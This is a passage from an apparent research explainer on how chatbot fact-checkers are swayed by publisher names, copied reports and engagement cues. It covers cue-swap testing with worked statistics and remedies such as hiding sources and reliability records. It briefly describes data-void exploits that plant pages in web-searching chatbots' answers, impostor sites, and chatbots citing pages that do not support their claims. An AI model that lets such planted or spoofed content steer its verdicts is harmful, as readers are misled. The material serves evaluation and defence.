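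The *Politico* figures are consistent with both explanations. In 68 of the 81 replies that cited a pink slime site, the chatbot also cited another source, so other material existed, but it may not have covered the same point. Chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, which the analysts attribute mainly to the left-leaning sites publishing more often. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in replies where Claude failed to debunk a story, but this is also inconclusive because thin coverage could have caused both the citations and the failures.

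Coverage may explain which pages a chatbot finds, and trust may explain what it does with them. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published one page on each of 56 subjects with little reliable coverage. Their pages appeared in 31% of chatbots' replies. When a chatbot cited or used one, it added a warning only 26.8% of the time. The gap in coverage explains why the chatbots found the page, but a lone page from an unknown site should change a verdict very little. A good fact-checker would have said the evidence was weak, or abstained.

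Another case suggests that chatbots ignore information they have about a source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes replies that used Pravda articles without mentioning the network's links to Russia, even though the chatbots' sources included reports of those links.

Abundant coverage can mislead chatbots too. In June 2025, a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Two reputable outlets, the *Telegraph* (rated 75 out of 100 by NewsGuard) and the Australian site News.com.au (rated 100), promoted it. The cargo airline involved denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but NewsGuard found that chatbots treated the story as fact. The case resembles the controlled tests in which copied reports made models more likely to accept false news, but it doesn't show whether the outlets' reputations or the number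 of reports had more influence.

A cue-swap test of the publisher's name would be decisive, but only a chatbot's developer can hold the search results fixed.

### What a wrong verdict does to readers

A chatbot's mistake matters more if readers believe it. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw fact-checks written by people, fact-checks by ChatGPT, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

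The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model that answered without searching the web. Its verdicts were:

| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT had a false acceptance rate of zero, which sounds ideal for a fact-checker. But it wrongly rejected 20% of the true headlines and abstained on most of the rest. DeVerna and colleagues measured how well participants could tell true news from false:

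**discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed**

Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18.1 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when participants had to see them, though that drop could be due to chance.

The effects were clearer for particular verdicts. Belief dropped by 12.8 points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false and rose by 9.1 points for the two false headlines it labeled uncertain. Averaged over the 20 true and 20 false headlines, these changes lower discernment by about 3.5 points (4/20 × 12.75 + 2/20 × 9.12), which is most of the overall decline.

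An "unsure" answer was therefore not harmless. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often began with phrases like "It is possible that", which readers may have taken as mild support for the headline. This group had only two false headlines, so the result could be due to how ChatGPT worded its replies to them. A platform could avoid the risk by sending uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer before readers see them.

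In one study, participants who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks believed false headlines more often, even headlines ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. The difference for those headlines was 29 points, but the fact-checks did not necessarily cause it, since participants may have checked mainly the headlines they already found plausible.

ChatGPT's poor result may also have had little to do with its being a machine. It gave the right verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT was usually unsure about those. Today's chatbots search the web and rarely decline to answer, so they should be more useful on recent news. The study is better evidence of how people react to wrong and uncertain verdicts than of how often chatbots now give them.

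University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw realistic posts from sources with high or low reputations, apparently checked by an AI system, by a person or by nobody. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both and tended to rely more on the news source's reputation. A trusted publisher's name could therefore weaken the effect of a correct fact-check on these readers, and it can also influence a language model's verdict.

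*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports on the second study, a Penn State experiment in which 291 people saw six headlines in simulated social media posts. The study found no overall difference in trust between AI and human fact-checkers. Participants considered AI better at spotting suspicious wording and humans better at comparing evidence from several sources. They also preferred fact-checks that explained their verdicts.

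*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* compares the influence of a chatbot's ratings with that of other labels. In the study, 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, on a four-step scale from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Another saw labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies the political leaning of news coverage.

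On average, the GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. But the GroundNews labels raised ratings across the board, while ChatGPT's assessments raised or lowered them according to the verdict and had similar effects across political groups. ChatGPT's assessments also increased willingness to share the most. In this sense they were more influential than the institutional labels, though the comparison favours ChatGPT because only its labels were about accuracy. Engagement counts had no significant effect. Since readers followed ChatGPT's verdicts in both directions, its mistakes would probably have influenced them too.

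*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes another Penn State experiment, in which 477 people asked a supposed health assistant a question and received false information, such as a claim that ginger could treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

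Some participants also saw a warning icon or a button for checking the evidence. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did, and they may already have been more doubtful. Still, this suggests that the links in a chatbot's reply offer little protection to readers who never open them.

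## Testing and building a fact-checker that resists these cues

The developer of a fact-checker can run a cue-swap test by changing one cue and keeping everything else fixed, including the search results, which users of a public chatbot can't control. Reading the model's explanations is a poor substitute for this test because they may leave out the cues that mattered. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that explanations from language models used as judges hardly ever include the cues that shifted their verdicts.

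### Running a cue-swap test

To measure the effect of a famous publisher's name, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect true and false items that human fact-checkers have already labelled. Items newer than the judge's training data are best, since the model can't have memorised the answers.
2. Save each item's text and the documents retrieved for it, so that every run uses the same evidence.
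3. Make versions of each item that name an unknown outlet, a famous outlet or no outlet. Change the name wherever it appears, including in web addresses, and use several outlets of each kind.
4. Let the judge answer "true", "false" or "unsure".
5. Run every version several times in random order, including exact repeats.
6. Compare the labels item by item.
7. Repeat the test on the whole system, with live search.

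The same steps would work for engagement cues, with versions that show a post with no counts, low counts or high counts.

A developer should rerun the unchanged prompt as well as test the edited one, because labels can change even when the prompt doesn't. When Lai reran the same prompt on the items DeepSeek-V3.2 had wrongly rejected, the model accepted 38% of them, so a useless edit would have seemed to correct that share. The developer should run both versions in the same session and on all the items, not just on earlier mistakes. Several runs of one item should count as one item, for example by taking the most common label, because counting them separately would exaggerate the sample size.

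The last step matters because a cue can change which documents the system finds. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a system that asks a model to write an imaginary fact-check of a claim and then searches for documents that resemble it. They told the model to support the claim, refute it or stay balanced. On average, any two of the resulting searches had only 42% to 56% of their combined documents in common, yet the final labels were fairly stable. A test that uses saved documents or compares only the final labels would miss such an effect on the search.

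### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests each of 1,000 false items twice, once under an unknown outlet's name and once under a famous one's. For simplicity, an answer of "unsure" counts as not accepting the item.

| False items | Accepted under the famous name | Not accepted under the famous name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted under the unknown name | 105 | 15 | 120 |
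| Not accepted under the unknown name | 85 | 795 | 880 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

The famous name raises the false acceptance rate from 12% to 19%. Only the 100 items whose label changed can show whether this is more than chance. If the name made no difference, about half of them should have changed in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

**McNemar statistic = (changes to "true" − changes from "true")² ÷ all changes = (85 − 15)² ÷ 100 = 49**

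Chance produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 49 is very strong evidence of an effect. If 55 items had changed to "true" and 45 had changed back, the same number of labels would have changed, but the statistic would be 1. An exact version of the test is better for small samples. Metales and colleagues used it on their 80 false claims about invented people. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three copies of a report instead of one, 22 verdicts changed to "true" and 12 changed back, which was not a significant difference.

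A developer who tests many cues also needs a stricter threshold for significance, because one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance. Metales and colleagues made 112 comparisons and used Holm's method, which requires the strongest result to have a probability below 0.05 ÷ 112 of arising by chance, the next strongest below 0.05 ÷ 111, and so on.

The developer then tests 1,000 true items, and the famous name raises the number accepted from 820 to 880. The name could have helped the judge tell true items from false ones, or simply made it readier to answer "true". Signal-detection theory separates these two effects. It treats the judge as giving each item a score and accepting the items that score above a bar. The measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

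**d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)**

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 88% becomes about 1.17. The height of the bar, c, is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed.

| | Unknown outlet | Famous outlet |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted | 82% | 88% |
| False items accepted | 12% | 19% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.09 | 2.05 |
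| Height of the bar, c | 0.13 | −0.15 |

Discrimination hardly changed, while the bar dropped. The famous name made the judge more willing to accept everything, true or false.

Most real streams of news contain far fewer false items than this test set. If 5% of 10,000 items are false, the judge wrongly accepts 60 of the 500 false items under the unknown name and 95 under the famous one. It also accepts more of the 9,500 true items under the famous name, 8,360 instead of 7,790. Correct decisions therefore rise by 535, even though the number of false items accepted rises by more than half. A developer who monitored only overall accuracy would think that the famous name had improved the system.

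Requiring less evidence for a famous outlet's stories can be justified if they are more often true. Under the standard assumptions of signal-detection theory, multiplying c by d′ gives the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the rest of the evidence must reach before the judge answers "true". That ratio is about 1.3 for the unknown outlet and 0.74 for the famous one, so the judge gave the famous name about 1.8 times as much weight as the unknown name. In the earlier example of the hospital's emergency ward, the newspaper deserved a likelihood ratio of 10 and the obscure website a ratio of 2, a fivefold difference. By that standard, this judge gave the famous name too little weight on average. But it could still have given the name too little weight on claims without other evidence and too much on claims that the evidence clearly refutes.

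### Whether a cue breaks ties or overrides evidence

The developer should therefore vary the strength of the evidence as well as the cue. As in the hospital example, a change of publisher can properly change the label only when no other evidence settles the question. A useful test set has items with no evidence beyond the report itself, items with weak or balanced evidence, and items with a document that settles the question. If changing the cue changes labels only in the first two groups, the model is using the cue only when the evidence is inconclusive, but if many labels in the last group also change, it is following the cue even against conclusive evidence.

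Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, combined the two factors in a test of seven vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles and changed the outlet's name at the top. Each article had a well-sourced version, with named sources and public records, and a version with warning signs, such as anonymous sources and sensational wording. The facts were the same in both. These are the probabilities of "yes" over "no" for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, converted from its average log-odds:

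| | Well-sourced article | Article with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, Reuters, *Guardian*, BBC | 99% | 83% |
| *Daily Mail*, *Daily Mirror*, *Sun*, *National Enquirer* | 27% | 1% |

The outlet and the article's sourcing both had an effect, but the outlet's was larger. Liao and Cao's source-override index divides the outlet's effect by the sourcing's effect. It was 1.79 for this model and above 1 for five of the seven models. The model could still recognise good sourcing. When asked directly whether an article cited specific sources, records or figures, it answered from the content and almost ignored the outlet.

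However, the table reports answers to "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", which is partly a question about the outlet, so it was reasonable to rely on the name. The articles also contained no proof for or against the story, so the results can't show whether a model would trust a famous name over a document like the admissions log. A developer could keep the two-by-two design but ask whether the claim is true and add decisive evidence to some of the items.

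### Error rates by type of news

A model can reject true stories of one type much more often than those of another, and an average hides the difference. In Lai's study, GPT-5.2 rejected 20.9% of real entertainment stories and 12.1% of real hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 17.5% and 7.4%, which averaged 15.4% over all the real stories because four-fifths of them were about entertainment. At the same rates, it would reject about 8% of true stories on a site where nine-tenths were hard news, and that total would barely reflect its higher error rate on entertainment.

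An outlet's reputation is also a better guide for some types of news than for others. Lai points out that the celebrity site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it, and that the *National Enquirer* broke the story of the politician John Edwards's affair when mainstream outlets had declined to pursue it. A developer should run the cue-swap test separately for each type of news and report false acceptances, false rejections and "unsure" answers for each. Each type needs a large sample, because even with 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard-news stories, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in DeepSeek's rates ran from 6.8 to 13.4 percentage points.

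The effect of a remedy can also depend on the model. When Lai told the models to act as fact-checkers of entertainment news, DeepSeek accepted 77 of the 155 real stories that it had rejected twice under the ordinary prompt. Some of those labels would probably have changed on a third run anyway, but half is a large share. DeepSeek accepted 46.1% of fake entertainment stories under the new prompt, compared with 48.7% before, so the prompt did not make it more likely to accept false news. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, the same prompt corrected only three of 33 false rejections and caused seven new ones.

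### Hiding the publisher or revealing it later

The most direct remedy is to hide the publisher's identity from the fact-checker. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models as agents that chose products, hotels or research papers. When one item met one fewer requirement than its rival, the agents still chose it about two-thirds of the time if it came from a preferred source and the rival came from a disfavoured one. They almost never chose the worse item when the sources were reversed. Hiding the source weakened the preference. The agents were not judging news, so the size of the effect may differ for a fact-checker.

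An outlet's web address or logo can still influence a model after the outlet's name is deleted from the text. In Liao and Cao's tests, a bare web address outweighed the article's sourcing in four of the seven models, and an outlet's logo still affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B when its name was hidden. Authors' names and quoted authorities had little effect on most of these models, although experts' job titles had strongly influenced models answering exam questions.

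Removing the source's name should not also remove the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that could read the document behind a claim with judges that couldn't. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported claims, where guessing scores 0.5. On 1,100 claims, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. More capable judges did no better at making up for the missing document.

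Hiding the publisher fails when its identity is the main evidence. In the hospital example, the closure is probable if the newspaper alone reports it, but not if only the obscure website does. A judge that can't see the names has to treat the two reports alike, and will either reject good breaking news or accept too much from unreliable sites. Hiding names inside the story can also remove evidence. "The hospital denied the closure" becomes almost useless when it is changed to "an organisation denied the closure".

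A staged design lets the judge use the publisher's identity but limits its influence. The judge first labels the item with the publisher hidden. The system stores that label, then reveals the publisher and asks for a second one. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a similar procedure for grading models' answers, in which each judge's score is locked before anyone reveals which model wrote the answer. Knowing the model's identity made a negligible difference to scores on factual questions but a significant one on politically sensitive questions.

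For news, the developer can limit how far the second label moves from the first. In the hospital example, the probability of the closure is about 1% with the log alone, and the newspaper's report should raise it only to 11%. If the second label is "true", the judge has given the newspaper's name far too much weight, and the system should flag the item. Staging requires at least one extra run for each item. It can also fail if the judge recognises the publisher from the writing style in the first stage, or keeps its first label when the publisher's record should have changed it.

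### Giving the judge a reliability record

A developer can replace the model's vague associations with an explicit record of the publisher instead of hiding the publisher's name. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, proposed giving models a short profile of each source's ownership, funding, political leaning and failed fact-checks. In one experiment, GPT-4 answered disputed questions from a single web page, with or without such a profile of the page's publisher. Eleven researchers compared the answers and preferred the version with the profile 165 times and the version without it 26 times, with 29 ties. They also rated the version with the profile less misleading, at 1.57 compared with 2.58 on a five-point scale. These ratings don't measure how often the answers were right.

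The language models that wrote the profiles left out many facts. Even with Google searches, GPT-3.5 recovered only 26.1% of the facts in the profiles that volunteers had written for Media Bias/Fact Check, and contradicted 6.3%. The scoring was strict, since even the volunteers' own profiles scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves. Some omissions, such as an editor's name, would matter little to a judge, but the ten profiles that Schlichtkrull examined by hand also omitted three failed fact-checks. Newer models still miss most of the facts. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) gave eight models a collection of 21,921 documents about 200 outlets. The best, GPT-4o mini, recovered 29.9% of the facts, and GPT-5 mini recovered 27.8%.

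A system can use a reliability record to discard documents, to rank them, or to inform the judge. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, compared the three on 611 claims for which Google had returned conflicting pages. The records came from Media Bias/Fact Check. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| | No record | Unreliable sources removed | Reliable sources ranked higher | Record shown to the judge |
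|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 67.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| Mistral | 77.6 | 77.7 | 75.1 | 79.9 |

Showing the record to the judge worked best, but the gains were small. About 80% of the claims were false, so a judge that always answered "false" would have done about as well as the best of these systems. Showing the record raised the average F1 score, which gives true and false claims equal weight, by about two points for Llama and Mistral. Ranking by reliability made the results worse, probably because the most reliable sources did not always have the most relevant evidence. Ge and colleagues also warn that removing unreliable sources can remove evidence the judge needs. The authority filter that raised accuracy on Yao and colleagues' questions has the same weakness.

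Models may also need training to use information about credibility. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, labelled each document as having high, medium or low credibility. In their hardest news test, three-quarters of the documents were fake, and the models had to choose between four answers. Adding the labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23% to 41%, but Llama 2 7B's only from 18% to 21%. Mistral 7B reached 32% with the labels, and a version trained to use them reached 61%. Discarding the low-credibility documents instead raised ChatGPT's accuracy only to 29%. This may be because the labels also reflected relevance, so a genuine but less relevant article could be discarded.

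This test was unusually favourable because Pan and colleagues had generated the fake articles themselves, so they knew which sources to mark as unreliable. A real system has to estimate credibility, and its mistakes can substantially reduce accuracy. In another of their tests, which used relevance labels, replacing a search program's labels with perfect ones raised the trained Llama model's average accuracy from 47% to 61%.

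An outlet's record also describes the outlet as a whole, while a generally reliable article may contain one false sentence. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits documents into single statements and has a language model score the credibility of each. It answered questions more accurately than earlier methods on three question sets with planted misinformation. But a model that scores statements from its own knowledge may give a low score to a true report of something new, and a news fact-checker often has to assess such reports.

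Impostor sites can exploit any system that looks up reputations by name. A more detailed record of *Le Point*'s reliability would have made the video that imitated the magazine more credible to such a system. A safer system would look up the record by verified web address and check that the outlet's own site carries the story. If it doesn't, the system should give the report the same weight as one from an unknown source. A new outlet with no record should also count as unknown, since a missing record is not evidence that it is unreliable.

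### Instructions, training and removing copies

Telling the judge to ignore the publisher is easy, but the results vary. In Liao and Cao's experiment, one sentence telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the outlet's influence by 89%. Khan and colleagues found that a similar instruction did little and sometimes strengthened models' preferences, though their task was different because the models had to choose between articles. An instruction that works can also go too far, because a judge that ignores the publisher entirely has the same trouble with breaking news as one that isn't given the name.

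Song and colleagues found that models may rely on preconceptions about a source when an item's description lacks information. Supplying the missing details reduced their preference for certain sources. A fact-checker can similarly search for more evidence before asking the model for a verdict, which also gives the model less reason to rely on the publisher's name.

Training can make a model more resistant to these cues, as it did when Schuster and colleagues taught a small model to ignore repeated text. But Song and colleagues found that rewarding a model for choosing better items can also teach it to use the source as a shortcut. If most of the true stories in a training set come from famous outlets, a model could score well by learning the outlets' names. Swapping the names at random during training would remove that shortcut, but it would also teach the model to ignore a publisher's record.

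When several outlets copy the same report, showing the judge only one version keeps it from counting the copies as confirmation. This does not fix a different error, accepting a false story because a single famous outlet published it. The fact-checker should remove copies before applying any rule that counts sources.

### Abstaining or asking a person

A judge that abstains on doubtful items makes fewer errors, but someone has to deal with those items. The number of abstentions depends heavily on the design. Bakke and Heggelund's model answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of 500 claims when it had no documents, but their full system did so for only 2.4%. Publishing the "unsure" labels is also risky because readers may take them as mild support for a claim.

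The decision to accept, reject or ask a person depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that a false acceptance costs 10 units, a false rejection 5 and a human review 1. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the expected costs are:

- **accept:** 10 × (1 − *p*)
- **reject:** 5 × *p*
- **review:** 1, if the reviewer is always right

Accepting a claim has the lowest expected loss when *p* is above 90%, rejecting it does when *p* is below 20%, and human review does in between. With one report from the respected newspaper, the claim that the emergency ward closed has a probability of 71% and should go to a person. A reprint doesn't change that probability. A second independent report from an equally good newspaper raises it to 96%, so the system can accept the claim. If the system instead has one report and the admissions log, the probability falls to 11%, and it can reject the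 claim. These rules require realistic probabilities, so the developer has to check that about 70% of the claims rated at 70% turn out to be true.

Breaking news will often fall into the middle range. While a reviewer looks for confirmation, the system can tell readers that one named outlet has reported the story and nobody has confirmed it. The system should then check again after a set time, because TMZ's report about Michael Jackson would have needed a new label within the hour.

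Human reviewers make mistakes too. Ge and colleagues asked four language-technology researchers to judge claims with conflicting evidence. They often answered "unsure", and their accuracy was about 50% with or without information about the sources. Accuracy fell slightly, from 49.5% to 48.5%, with profiles that included machine-written material, but this difference means little with only 20 claims. If a reviewer is wrong half the time, sending the hospital claim for review has an expected loss of about 4.2 units, compared with 2.9 for accepting it. Human review is therefore worthwhile only if the reviewers have the time and skill to find new evidence.

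These cues also influence people. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels biased people's judgments of faulty arguments more than those of language models. In Ge and colleagues' study, annotators trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. Reviewers should therefore see the claim and the evidence first and record a provisional verdict before they see the publisher's name and the judge's label.

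They should also open the pages the judge cites. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the stated facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. More searching lowered the share of supported facts, which fell from 79% to 17% when the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a reviewer who sees only a working link to a respected outlet could easily accept a claim that the outlet never made.

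A newsroom can choose items for review by running the cue-swap test on live items and sending a person every item whose label changes with the publisher's name. In the worked example, this would catch 50 of the 500 false items. If all the items came from famous outlets and the reviewers were always right, wrongly accepted items would fall from 95 to about 53. The test would miss the remaining items because the judge accepts them under either name. The reviewers would also receive at least 570 true items, since the increase in accepted true items from 7,790 to 8,360 requires at least that many changed labels. Nichols and colleagues cite an estimate that checking one claim can take a journalist a full day, so few newsrooms could review all 620. Newsrooms could start with the items that would do the most harm if the label were wrong, and with those where the judge's label contradicts a document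 that should have settled the question.
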